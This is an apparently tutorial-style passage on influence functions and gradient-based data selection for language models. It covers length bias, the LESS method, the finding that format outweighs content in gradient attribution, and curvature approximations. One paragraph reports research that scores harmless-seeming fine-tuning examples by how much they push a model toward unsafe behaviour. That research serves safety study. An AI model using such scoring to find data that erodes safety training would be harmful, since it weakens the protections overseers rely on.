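The influence formula differentiates the loss that training minimised, so each token should have the same weight in the training gradient as it had in training. Suppose a batch contains one response of 4 tokens and another of 100. Some trainers average within each response and then across responses, which gives each token a weight of 1/8 in the short response and 1/200 in the long one. The right choice is then $G_{\text{mean}}$. Other trainers average over all 104 tokens at once, which gives every token a weight of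 1/104. The right choice is then $G_{\text{sum}}$, up to a constant factor, provided that all batches contain about the same number of tokens. The two ways of averaging give the same weights if a batch holds only one response. Computing influence scores therefore requires knowing how the trainer formed its batches as well as which loss it used.

Reinforcement learning raises the same issue. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a length bias in GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm whose standard version gives longer responses smaller gradients. GRPO therefore reinforces good responses and penalizes bad ones more strongly when they are short. A score that corrected for length would misrepresent such a run, because the short responses did have more effect on the model. DPO sums log-probabilities without dividing by length, so length affects its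 margin too.

### Why short responses score high

The effect of averaging is easiest to see with gradient similarity, which here means the dot product of the training gradient and the gradient of the loss on the query. As with TracIn, a positive value means training on the example makes the query text more likely.

If the $T$ token gradients are orthogonal unit vectors and one of them equals the query gradient, then the dot product of the query gradient with $G_{\text{sum}}$ is 1, and with $G_{\text{mean}}$ it is $1/T$. By Pythagoras, $G_{\text{sum}}$ has length $\sqrt T$, so the cosine between the query gradient and either vector is $1/\sqrt T$.

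| Response length | Dot product, averaged | Dot product, summed | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 tokens | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 |

Both responses contain the same single relevant token. The short response's score is 25 times higher with averaging and 5 times higher with cosine, so cosine reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The sum is the same for both responses here, but it is higher for long responses when relevance is spread throughout the text. If every token gradient pointed in the query's direction, the average and the cosine would be 1 at both lengths, while the sums would be 4 and 100.

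In real models, the norm of the averaged gradient falls as responses get longer. Xia and colleagues found this in all four instruction datasets used for LESS, their method for selecting fine-tuning data. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) reports a consistently negative correlation between gradient norm and the number of response tokens while fine-tuning LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 examples, with gradients measured at checkpoints saved every 10 steps.

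Cancellation is one explanation. If each token gradient were a direction shared by the whole response plus independent noise, averaging over more tokens would remove more of the noise. Xia and colleagues consider this model but doubt that the noise is independent, because tokens in a text are related. The measured decline is also slower than in the example with right angles. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *In Good GRACEs*, used gradients to decide which large model's responses would best train a smaller one, and found that the norm falls roughly as $1/\log T$. Between 4 and 100 tokens, it would therefore fall by a factor of 3.3, compared with 5 in the right-angle example. They compensate by multiplying each averaged gradient by $\log T$. The correction is empirical, and it would give a one-token response a weight of zero.

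Short responses also tend to have higher losses per token. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that responses of 4 to 9 tokens in Dolly, a set of human-written instructions and answers, had average losses ranging from 2 to 12, while those of medium and long responses were mostly between 1 and 4. The first token is hard to predict because a reply can start in many ways, and the end of the text is hard to predict when it comes after only a few words. These two high losses raise the average more in a short response because it has fewer other tokens.

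To find harmless-seeming examples that make a model less safe, Wang and colleagues scored each example by how far it pushed the parameters in an unsafe direction. Without normalisation, the 1,000 responses in the highest-scoring group averaged 12 tokens, and higher-scoring groups did not reliably make the model less safe. When they grouped examples by length and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each group, the group with the shortest responses left the model safest, and 1.8% of harmful requests succeeded. They now divide the update in each part of the network by its norm.

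The effect also occurs with reinforcement learning gradients. In *LearnAlign* (2025), selecting training problems by unnormalised gradient matching favoured much shorter responses and lowered performance. *LearnAlign* replaces the gradient norm with a measure based on how often the model solves a problem.

### LESS, step by step

LESS (low-rank gradient similarity search) uses a few examples of a target task to pick the fine-tuning data that should help most with that task. Xia and colleagues selected from a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples. The method has five steps.

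1. Warm up the model. LESS trains it with LoRA on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs and saves a checkpoint after each epoch.
2. Compute an Adam update for every example in the pool at every checkpoint. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, $m$, and of their squares, $v$. LESS mixes the example's gradient into both, and the update is roughly $\Gamma=m/\sqrt{v}$.
3. Project the updates. With LoRA, Llama-2-7B has 135 million trainable parameters. Multiplying by a random matrix of plus and minus ones compresses each update to 8,192 numbers while approximately preserving dot products. The gradients of the target examples go through the same projection.
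4. Take cosines. A benchmark usually consists of several subtasks, such as school subjects or languages. LESS averages the gradients of the target examples in each subtask, takes the cosine with each update, and adds up the cosines over the checkpoints, weighted by learning rate.
5. Select the data. Each example's final score is its highest score on any subtask. LESS keeps the top 5% of the pool and trains the final model on it.

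LESS needs the warm-up because it uses checkpoints to choose the training data, but the checkpoints a run passes through depend on that data. It also uses Adam's running averages, which exist only once training has begun. Without the warm-up, using gradients from the pretrained Llama-2-7B, the selected data gave an average score of 46.2 over three benchmarks, about the same as random data at 46.0. With the warm-up, the average was 49.3.

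Xia and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects; TyDiQA, which asks questions about passages in several languages; and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks that models answer with worked steps. Training on the 5% of the data that LESS selected gave higher scores than training on a random 5% in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and higher scores than training on the full pool in five of them.

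They also repeated the selection with dot products instead of cosines. The table shows benchmark scores for Llama-2-7B, with the average length of the selected responses in brackets.

| Benchmark | Random selection | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 (105 tokens) | 47.3 (11 tokens) | 50.2 (15 tokens) |
| TyDiQA | 52.7 (105 tokens) | 52.3 (20 tokens) | 56.2 (44 tokens) |
| BBH | 38.9 (105 tokens) | 37.4 (19 tokens) | 41.5 (101 tokens) |

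On TyDiQA and BBH, selecting examples by dot product did worse than selecting them at random. But a preference for short responses isn't always a mistake. Cosine similarity also selected very short responses for MMLU, where the correct answer is a single letter, and it gave the best result there.

Xia and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on short texts doesn't learn to write long ones. They seem right to treat the ablation as a reason to select individual tokens and not as a failure of the influence formula. If the trainer averages within each response, a short response can move the parameters further than a long one, and the averaged dot product correctly reflects this. But the dot product estimates the effect of a small change in the data, and LESS uses the ranking to replace the whole training set. At that scale, the combined effect of the examples is no longer the sum of their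 individual effects. As Xia and colleagues point out, two copies of an example get equally high scores, although the second copy probably teaches the model little.

Other selection methods, including *ClusterUCB* (2025), also use normalisation, and there is a version of LESS for DPO. But query length can still distort the selection. If the query also consists of $T'$ tokens with orthogonal gradients, and it shares one direction with the training example, their cosine is $1/\sqrt{TT'}$. For a single query, the factor $1/\sqrt{T'}$ is the same for all training examples. LESS, however, takes each example's highest score over many subtasks, so more of the selected data can come from matches to subtasks with short answers.

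*Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.77 between average influence and answer length across six of its seven target tasks. MMLU had the shortest answers and the highest influence, yet performance on it got worse. Six tasks is a small sample, and the seventh, instruction-following, did not fit the pattern. Across individual target examples, the correlation was only −0.08, so length explains at most part of the problem.

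### What cosine gives up

Normalising the query gradient does not change the ranking, but normalising the training gradients removes information about the size of each example's effect.

Suppose the query gradient is $(1,0)$ and the gradients of training examples A and B are $(0.1,0)$ and $(3,4)$. The dot products are 0.1 for A and 3 for B, so a gradient step on B changes the query 30 times as much as a step on A. The cosines are 1 and 0.6, so ranking by cosine puts A first. A gradient as small as A's is typical of an example that the model already fits well.

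Dot products are also additive. The combined gradient of A and B is $(3.1,4)$, and its dot product with the query is 3.1, the sum of the two separate scores. The cosines sum to 1.6, which is above the maximum of 1, while the cosine of the combined gradient is 0.61. We therefore can't add cosines over a group of examples to estimate the effect of removing the group. The LDS adds scores in this way. An evaluator can still compute it for cosine scores, and they may do well, but no derivation implies that they should.

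Cosine similarity also removes the effect of the trainer's weighting. $G_{\text{sum}}$ and $G_{\text{mean}}$ point in the same direction, so their cosines are identical, whichever one the trainer used. This is convenient for selecting data, but the score can't reflect how much weight a long response had in training.

LESS builds on TracIn, which credits examples one optimisation step at a time, so its scores would not closely predict the effect of retraining even without cosine similarity. Cosine similarity also discards the size of each one-step effect. This may be worthwhile for choosing data, as the ablation suggests. For estimating how much a model would change without certain conversations, the dot product with the trainer's own weighting is a better starting point, though the estimate must also account for curvature.

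### Splitting a score among tokens

A score for a whole example doesn't show which part of the text produced it. An exact formula can identify that part for the linear layers that hold most of a language model's weights. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula in a software library for data attribution.

A linear layer with weight matrix $W$ turns an input vector $a_t$ at position $t$ into an output $Wa_t$. Let $\delta_t$ be the derivative of the example's loss with respect to that output. By the chain rule, the gradient for $W$ is a sum over positions, $\sum_t\delta_t a_t^{\top}$. For a training example and a query, whose vectors carry a prime, the dot product of the two gradients is

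$$\langle G,G'\rangle=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T'}(a_t\cdot a'_s)\,(\delta_t\cdot\delta'_s).$$

Here $T$ and $T'$ count all positions, including those in the prompt. Each pair of positions contributes the dot product of the layer's inputs multiplied by the dot product of the two losses' derivatives with respect to the layer's outputs. If the inputs have a dot product of 0.8, the pair adds 0.4 when the derivatives have a dot product of 0.5 and subtracts 0.4 when theirs is −0.5. Summing over the query positions $s$ and all linear layers gives a score for each position in the training example.

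The formula also saves memory when texts are short. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, storing all the $a_t$ and $\delta_t$ takes less space than storing the full gradient if the text has fewer than 2,048 tokens. But the number of token pairs grows with the product of the two lengths, so for long texts it can be faster to build the full gradients. The library estimates how much computation each method needs and uses the one that needs less.

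Cosine similarity also splits into a sum of token contributions, because each contribution is divided by the same norms of the two full gradients. LESS's scores don't split this way, because Adam's update is not a linear function of the gradient. Adam divides by a square root that depends on the example's whole gradient, so the update for a response is not the sum of the updates for its tokens.

Position scores are easy to misread. Later positions draw on earlier ones, so the derivative $\delta_t$ includes the effect of position $t$ on the losses of all later tokens. A word in the prompt can therefore get a high score even though SFT computes no loss on the prompt. The score means that processing at this position contributed to the gradient, perhaps because the word helped to predict something much later in the response. Computing a separate gradient for each loss $\ell_t$ would show which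 predicted tokens mattered. Xia and colleagues consider that too much computation for an entire dataset, but the Bayesian influence functions of Kreer and colleagues offer another way to get per-token scores.

Position scores also do not predict what would happen if someone deleted a word, because the deletion would change the context of every later token, and therefore the vectors $a_t$ and $\delta_t$ that the formula holds fixed. Because contributions can be negative, an example with a total near zero may still contain tokens with strong effects in opposite directions. Position scores are more useful for checking a surprising result. If a conversation ranks high for flattery and nearly all of its score comes from the opening "Yes", the match may have little to do with praise.

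### Format and content

Xia and colleagues say that LESS "goes beyond surface form cues" and finds data that involves the reasoning skills a task needs. One of their examples starts from a Bengali TyDiQA question about a passage. A method that matches words and another that matches the model's internal representations both selected Bengali texts from unrelated tasks (filling in a missing word and classifying hate speech). LESS selected an English question about a passage on quantum computers.

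This shows that LESS can match examples across languages, but not whether it matches them by reasoning or by format. The Bengali and English questions both come with a passage and ask for a short answer, and both answers are years (1905 and 1998). A method that matched only the format of the answer could have selected the same example.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, designed an experiment to tell the two apart. They took questions from five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science, and predicting the output of computer code. They then rewrote each benchmark in seven answer formats:

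- two formats that ask for a judgment, True/False and Yes/No;
- four multiple-choice formats, with options labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4;
- one format that asks for the answer in JSON, a notation for structured data.

This gave 35 datasets, two of which can share a task but not a format, or the reverse. Kim and colleagues computed the gradient of the average answer-token loss for each of 64 examples per dataset. They left out the parameters that convert tokens to vectors and back, so that two datasets could not look alike merely because their answers used the same tokens. The alignment of datasets A and B is $\hat c(A,B)$, the average cosine between the gradients of an example from A and an example from B, taken over all such pairs.

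Noise makes these averages too small. If the gradients within a dataset differ a lot from one another, its average cosine with any other dataset will be low, even if the two share an underlying direction. Kim and colleagues therefore divided by the average cosines within the two datasets, $c_A$ and $c_B$:

$$\tilde c(A,B)=\frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A c_B}}.$$

For example, if the average cosine is 0.25 within one dataset, 0.16 within the other and 0.08 between them, the corrected alignment is $0.08/\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.16} = 0.4$. The correction is exact if each gradient is the sum of a direction shared across its dataset and independent noise.

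Alignment was about 0.4 between datasets with different tasks but the same type of format, and about 0 between datasets with the same task but different types of format. The 280 pairs that shared neither had a mean alignment of −0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.008. So the gradient of a mathematics problem with options A to D was similar to that of a history question with options 1 to 4, but almost unrelated to that of the same mathematics problem written as a True/False question. The same order appeared in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and at checkpoints throughout pretraining and after SFT and DPO.

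The experiment has some limits as a test of LESS's claim. Rewriting a question in another format can change the task itself, since checking a proposed answer to a sum is different from working it out. None of the seven formats contains worked reasoning, so the results don't show whether the gradients of two long solutions would align because the solutions use the same method. Kim and colleagues also note that they used only English questions and only one format in which the model writes structured text. But the finding does rule out the common inference that two short-answer examples with similar gradients must involve the same knowledge or skill.

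They then examined the 13,533 examples that LESS had selected for each of the three benchmarks, using data released by Xia and colleagues. They sorted the examples by answer format with a set of rules that matched human labels on 27 of 30 test cases. Every selection overrepresented the benchmark's own format.

| Benchmark | Its answer format | Share of the pool | Share of the selection, relative to the pool |
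|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | One letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times |
| BBH | Worked steps | 3.2% | 2.4 times |
| TyDiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times |

For rare formats, a large multiple can still mean a small share of the selection. Letter answers appeared in the MMLU selection at 3.7 times their share of the pool, but made up only about 3% of it. Long free-form answers changed more, falling from 68% of the pool to about a fifth of that share in the selection. The BBH figure also depends on how examples are classified. It fell from 2.4 to 1.7 when Kim and colleagues counted every example from a dataset of worked solutions as having worked steps. This part of the study also doesn't control for content, so the selection for MMLU may favor letter answers because of their format or because multiple-choice questions tend to test similar knowledge. Only the experiment with rewritten questions separates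 the two explanations.

Kim and colleagues concede that data in the right format often improves benchmark scores. They dispute what the gradients mean, not the gains that LESS achieved. Someone who only wants a higher MMLU score may be happy with examples that teach a model to answer with one letter.

The distinction matters more when someone wants to explain a behaviour. If a query is a short, enthusiastic reply, gradient similarity may rank short, enthusiastic replies first, whether or not they taught the model to flatter. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study in which matching gradients to harmful examples turned up lists, bullet points and mathematics questions. They recommend comparing any gradient method with a baseline that controls for format. For the flattering model, one could check whether the top-ranked conversations have more effect than random ones of the same length and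 style. Measuring the difference between two replies in the same format might also help, because much of what the replies share would cancel, but Kim and colleagues didn't test this.

### Lower loss and better answers

If gradient similarity mostly tracks format, training on the data it selects should make the target answers more probable without always improving task performance. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, although they did not vary format.

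They compared LESS's gradient features with two alternatives, the base model's internal representations and the output of a separate sentence encoder. With each, they ordered a pool of instruction data by similarity to the target examples, divided it into ten bands, and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each band. Only LESS produced a loss on the target examples that rose steadily with distance. Accuracy also fell with distance on four of five benchmarks. Yet in the closest bands, the sentence encoder's selection gave higher accuracy than LESS's on four of the five benchmarks, despite a much higher loss. Xia and colleagues had acknowledged that a lower loss did not always bring higher accuracy in their own results either.

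LESS's performance also depends partly on how it selects examples from their scores. Its rule, which takes the examples with the highest score on any target, did worse than other selection rules on three of the five benchmarks. Nayak and colleagues suspect that this rule picks data close to only some of the targets, which we would also expect if targets with short answers get higher cosines. Taking the nearest remaining training example for each target in turn tended to work best for small selections.

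The advantage over random data shrank as the selections grew from 500 to 10,000 examples, and random subsets often matched or beat popular methods. In some settings, fine-tuning on even the best selection did not improve on the original model. The results also changed when Nayak and colleagues switched to a different data pool, Dolci Instruct. LESS's distances still tracked the loss on the target examples, but the two alternatives matched or beat LESS on the benchmarks.

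## Curvature estimates for next-token models

Gradient similarity treats every direction in parameter space alike. The influence formula also includes the inverse curvature, which can change which examples rank highest.

Our example model has two parameters, and its training loss is steep in the first direction and nearly flat in the second, so $H=\text{diag}(8,\,0.5)$. The measurement gradient is $(1,1)$, and we want to rank two training examples.

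| Example | Training gradient | Score without curvature | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−4, 0) | 4 | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| B | (0, −1) | 1 | 1/0.5 = 2 |

A's gradient is four times as long as B's, but the curvature in its direction is sixteen times as high. Giving A more weight therefore changes the measurement less than giving B more weight, which reverses their order. In a language model, a direction that affects predictions throughout the training data, perhaps through common formatting, will usually have high curvature. A direction that matters for only a few conversations will be nearly flat, so including the curvature should favour examples from which the model learns something rare.

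### Why not use the exact Hessian?

The first obstacle is the size of the Hessian. According to *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026), a model with $m$ parameters requires storing on the order of $m^2$ numbers, and inverting the matrix takes on the order of $m^3$ operations. Even the 42 million LoRA parameters in Min and colleagues' experiments would give a Hessian with about $1.8\times10^{15}$ entries, or 7 petabytes at four bytes each.

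Iterative solvers avoid storing the Hessian because they only need its products with vectors, each of which takes about as much computation as a few gradients. But *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) points out that these solvers often need thousands of steps for each query.

The Hessian's zero and negative eigenvalues are a separate problem. If the second curvature in the example were 0, B's score would be infinite. If it were −0.5, the score would be −2, even though a small training step on B raises the measurement. Too little damping can make the error larger. Adding 0.4 to the diagonal changes the −0.5 to −0.1 and B's score from −2 to −10. The damping constant has to exceed the size of the most negative eigenvalue before the damped matrix behaves like the curvature at a minimum.

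### The Gauss–Newton matrix for text

The usual replacement for the Hessian is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues. At position $t$, the model computes one number for each token in the vocabulary, its logit, and turns the vector of logits $s_t$ into probabilities $p_t$. Let $J_t$ be the matrix of derivatives of these logits with respect to the parameters, and let $e_{y_t}$ be the vector with a 1 at the actual next token and 0 elsewhere. For the token loss $\ell_t=-\log p_{t,y_t}$, the first and second derivatives with respect to the logits are

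$$\frac{\partial\ell_t}{\partial s_t}=p_t-e_{y_t},\qquad M_t=\frac{\partial^2\ell_t}{\partial s_t^2}=\text{diag}(p_t)-p_tp_t^{\top}.$$

By the chain rule, the Hessian with respect to the parameters has two parts:

$$\nabla^2\ell_t=J_t^{\top}M_tJ_t+\sum_v\big(p_t-e_{y_t}\big)_v\,\nabla^2s_{t,v}.$$

The first part comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the logits, and the second from the curvature of the logits as functions of the parameters. Gauss–Newton keeps only the first. The response loss is a sum over tokens, so its Gauss–Newton matrix is too:

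$$G(x,y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}J_t^{\top}M_tJ_t.$$

Averaging $G(x,y)$ over the training examples gives the matrix $G$ that replaces $H$. If the training loss weights tokens differently, each token's term in the sum needs that token's weight.

We can see why $G$ has no negative eigenvalues by computing the curvature in a direction $u$. Since $M_t$ is a covariance matrix,

$$u^{\top}G(x,y)\,u=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{Var}_{v\sim p_t}\big[(J_tu)_v\big].$$

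The curvature is the variance of the change in the logits, computed under the model's own probabilities. A change that raises all logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged and has no curvature. Positions where one token has probability close to 1 also contribute little. With two possible tokens, changing the difference between their logits by 1 gives a variance of 0.25 when both are equally likely, but 0.0099 when one has probability 0.99.

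The part of the Hessian that Gauss–Newton drops would vanish if the model predicted every token with certainty, which it can't do for open-ended text. It can still be small on average if the model's probabilities match how often each token follows a given context. Neither condition is likely to hold early in training.

### Sampled labels and real labels

Computing $J_t$ for a whole vocabulary would take a separate backward pass for each token. Sampling avoids this. At each position, draw a label $\tilde y_t$ from $p_t$, keeping the real text as context, and compute the gradient of its loss, $\tilde g_t=J_t^{\top}(p_t-e_{\tilde y_t})$. The average of $e_{\tilde y_t}$ is $p_t$, so $\tilde g_t$ has mean zero, and its covariance is $J_t^{\top}M_tJ_t$. Labels at different positions are independent, so the products of their gradients average to zero, leaving

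$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_t\tilde g_t\Big)\Big(\sum_t\tilde g_t\Big)^{\top}\right]=\sum_tJ_t^{\top}M_tJ_t=G(x,y).$$

The left-hand side is the Fisher matrix. The equality, which *Steering by Influence* (2026) also uses, makes it possible to estimate $G$ with ordinary backward passes. The sampled tokens serve only as labels. Feeding them back into the context would measure the curvature on texts the model wrote instead of on the training texts.

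If the loss is an average over $T$ tokens, its Gauss–Newton matrix is $G(x,y)/T$, but the expected outer product of its sampled gradients is $G(x,y)/T^2$. Using the outer product as the curvature estimate therefore understates the curvature by a factor of $T$, so the error is larger for longer responses. It is safer to sample gradients of the summed loss and then apply the $1/T$ weight to their outer products.

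Using the real labels would save the sampling step, but it gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher. Real labels are fixed, so their gradients $g_t$ don't have mean zero, and products between positions need not cancel:

$$\Big(\sum_tg_t\Big)\Big(\sum_tg_t\Big)^{\top}=\sum_tg_tg_t^{\top}+\sum_{t\neq s}g_tg_s^{\top}.$$

Suppose a single parameter sets the log-odds between two tokens at 100 positions, and both tokens have probability 0.5. The Gauss–Newton curvature is $100\times0.25=25$. If the text repeats the same token 100 times, the gradient at every position is −0.5, so the empirical Fisher is $(-50)^2=2{,}500$. If each token appears 50 times, the gradients cancel and the empirical Fisher is 0. The terms with $t=s$ add up to 25 in both cases, so the difference between the empirical Fisher and the Gauss–Newton curvature comes entirely from the cross-terms.

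The cross-terms may average out over many varied texts. They are less likely to do so in a fine-tuning set whose responses share a style or language to which the model still assigns low probability, because its errors at different positions will then point in the same direction. Even without the cross-terms, the empirical Fisher can shrink much faster than the Gauss–Newton matrix as the model fits its training data. When a model assigns probability 0.99 to each correct token, the squared gradient at each position is 0.0001, which is 1/99 of the Gauss–Newton value.

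### K-FAC and EK-FAC

The Gauss–Newton matrix is as large as the Hessian, so it also needs compressing. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) does this for linear layers. It starts from the same layer gradient as the token scores, $\sum_t\delta_ta_t^{\top}$, where $a_t$ are the inputs and $\delta_t$ the output derivatives, but computes it with sampled labels. Written as a vector, each term is the Kronecker product $a_t\otimes\delta_t$, which contains every product of an entry of $a_t$ and an entry of $\delta_t$.

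1. Separate the layers. K-FAC sets the curvature between different weight matrices to zero, leaving one block for each matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, that block still has $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries.
2. Treat positions as independent. The exact block contains products of every position with every other. K-FAC keeps only the products of each position with itself.
3. Treat inputs and derivatives as independent. K-FAC replaces the average of $a_ta_t^{\top}\otimes\delta_t\delta_t^{\top}$ with $C_a\otimes C_\delta$, where $C_a$ is the average of $a_ta_t^{\top}$ and $C_\delta$ the average of $\delta_t\delta_t^{\top}$.
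4. Invert the two factors. Applying the inverse block to a gradient matrix $V$ gives $C_\delta^{-1}VC_a^{-1}$, up to a constant. In the example this takes two inverses of size 4,096 × 4,096.

All three assumptions fit text less well. Layers can affect the same predictions, as the two matrices in LoRA do. Suppose these matrices are single numbers, $B=A=1$, and the loss has curvature 1 in their product. The Gauss–Newton matrix for the pair then has a 1 in every entry, and the curvature is zero in the direction that raises one number and lowers the other by the same amount. Treating the layers separately removes the off-diagonal entries, which gives this direction positive curvature and makes every influence score twice too large. The ranking of examples stays the same here because every score doubles, but this is not guaranteed for larger matrices.

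The assumption that positions are independent fails because attention lets later tokens draw on earlier ones. Sampling labels removes the correlations between the gradients of different token losses, but each token loss produces derivatives at many earlier positions, and those derivatives are correlated. The block for $T$ positions would be $T$ times that of one position if their contributions were independent with mean zero, and $T^2$ times if they were identical. A single correction factor can't fix this, because the correlations are probably stronger in some directions, such as those that encode the topic of a text, than in others.

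The third assumption is easiest to check with a single weight. Suppose its input is 1 and the derivative is 0 at half the positions, where the next token is predictable, and the input is 0 and the derivative is 1 at the rest. The weight's gradient is zero at every position, so its true curvature is 0, but the K-FAC estimate is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14$. If the input and derivative were both 1 at the same half of the positions and 0 elsewhere, the true curvature would be $\tfrac12$ and the K-FAC estimate would still be $\tfrac14$.

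EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, repairs part of this. It computes the eigenvectors $q_k$ of $C_a$ and $r_j$ of $C_\delta$, and keeps the directions they define. K-FAC takes the curvature along each direction to be the product of the two eigenvalues. EK-FAC measures it instead, using the sampled gradient of the whole text:

$$\Lambda_{jk}=\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(r_j^{\top}\Big(\sum_t\delta_ta_t^{\top}\Big)q_k\Big)^2\right].$$

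This square includes the correlations between positions and between inputs and derivatives, so the curvature along each chosen direction is correct apart from sampling error. The directions still come from factors that ignored those correlations, and EK-FAC treats each layer separately. It covers only linear and convolutional layers, as Kreer and colleagues note, and users often restrict it further. *Steering by Influence* applies it only to the feed-forward layers, as did the work that estimated influence for pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters.

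### What damping does to the ranking

Damping replaces $G$ with $G+\lambda I$, which adds $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue. Because $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, any positive $\lambda$ makes the sum invertible. EK-FAC adds $\lambda$ to each $\Lambda_{jk}$ before dividing.

The choice of $\lambda$ can decide the ranking. In the two-parameter example, the scores become $4/(8+\lambda)$ and $1/(0.5+\lambda)$.

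| Damping $\lambda$ | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | B |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 1.67 | B |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Tie |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.10 | A |

Damping barely affects directions with curvature far above $\lambda$. In directions with curvature far below it, the method effectively ignores the curvature and divides by $\lambda$. With very strong damping, the ranking becomes that of gradient similarity. Adding $\lambda$ is also equivalent to penalising movement away from the trained parameters, so the score estimates how the model would respond if its parameters had to stay near their trained values. An influence study that doesn't report its damping is therefore hard to interpret.

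### DataInf and LoRA

DataInf, a method designed for LoRA fine-tuning, avoids matrix inversion altogether. Liu and colleagues class it as a closed-form approximation to the inverse curvature. It handles each LoRA matrix separately and starts from the empirical Fisher, using the gradients $g_1,\dots,g_n$ of the training examples with their real labels. Instead of averaging the matrices $g_ig_i^{\top}$ and inverting the result, it inverts each damped matrix and averages the inverses:

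$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_ig_ig_i^{\top}+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}v\;\approx\;\frac1n\sum_i\frac1\lambda\left(v-\frac{g_i\cdot v}{\lambda+\lVert g_i\rVert^2}\,g_i\right).$$

The right-hand side contains only dot products and sums, so the method doesn't need to build a large matrix. LoRA helps by keeping the gradient vectors short. It also limits the error from the swap, because that error can grow with the number of parameters in a matrix.

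That error can be large. Suppose all gradients have the same length, and one eigenvector of the empirical Fisher accounts for 10% of the squared length of each and has curvature $100\lambda$. The exact formula multiplies a query gradient in this direction by $1/(101\lambda)$, while DataInf multiplies it by about $0.9/\lambda$, which is about 90 times too much. In general, DataInf can reduce such a direction's weight only by the share of the gradients' squared length that lies in it. If the gradients spread over many directions, its ranking will be close to that of gradient similarity.

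### Does better curvature give better scores?

The influence formula is itself an approximation, so more accurate curvature may not improve its predictions. Hong and colleagues tested this on networks small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. They trained tanh networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 × 8 pixels, and varied the training time, depth and width. For each setting, they used LDS to compare five versions of the curvature, retraining on 100 random halves of the data with 50 random seeds each. To avoid choosing a damping constant, they ignored eigenvalues with absolute value below $10^{-4}$.

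Influence scores computed with more accurate curvature generally predicted the results of retraining better. The exact Hessian did about as well as Gauss–Newton or better. Next came Gauss–Newton with each layer treated separately, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The differences narrowed as training approached convergence. The table shows how much each simplification contributed to the fall in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC in an eight-layer network.

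| Simplification | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Separating the layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Using EK-FAC within layers | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| Replacing EK-FAC with K-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

Hong and colleagues conclude that K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues account for most of the curvature error and most of the lost influence quality. Their measurements roughly support the claim about curvature error, since the last step accounted for 60%, 58% and 41% of it at the three training times. But that step was never the largest contributor to the fall in LDS in this table, so the claim about influence quality looks too strong.

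The result after 10 epochs is more worrying for fine-tuning, which also tends to stop early. Switching from the Hessian to Gauss–Newton added only 3.5% of the curvature error but caused most of the fall in LDS. The exact Hessian did well there even though the calculation kept any negative eigenvalues larger in magnitude than the cutoff. Methods for language models almost always use Gauss–Newton, and no one can compute the exact Hessian at that scale to measure what is lost. However, Hong and colleagues did not test transformers or text, and a different cutoff or ordinary damping might have changed how the methods ranked.

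Evidence for EK-FAC from language models is mixed. *Under the Influence* found no clear gain over K-FAC in GPT-2-style models, but it applied both methods to compressed gradients, which may have hidden the difference. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) used uncompressed gradients on GPT-2 and found that EK-FAC predicted the results of retraining best among the tested methods that scale to billions of parameters.

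### Sampling near the trained weights

Kreer and colleagues' Bayesian influence function replaces the inverse with random sampling. Instead of a single trained model, it considers a cloud of models around the trained parameters $\hat\theta$, in which those with lower training loss are more likely:

$$q(\theta)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_iL(z_i,\theta)-\frac\gamma2\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2\Big).$$

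The constant $\gamma$ keeps the cloud near $\hat\theta$. Giving example $z_i$ more weight shifts the cloud towards models that fit it better, and differentiating the average measurement with respect to that weight gives

$$\text{BIF}(z_i,f)=-\text{Cov}_{\theta\sim q}\big(L(z_i,\theta),f(\theta)\big).$$

The score is positive if the measurement tends to be high in models where the loss on $z_i$ is low. The cloud spreads further in flat directions, so its shape reflects the curvature even though no Hessian appears in the score. In the two-parameter example without damping, a Gaussian cloud has variance 1/8 in the steep direction and 2 in the flat one. The covariances give A a score of $4\times\tfrac18=0.5$ and B a score of $1\times2=2$, as before. For a smooth loss with a proper minimum, the leading term of the covariance is the ordinary influence function with damping $\gamma$. The covariance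 also includes higher-order effects that the ordinary formula leaves out.

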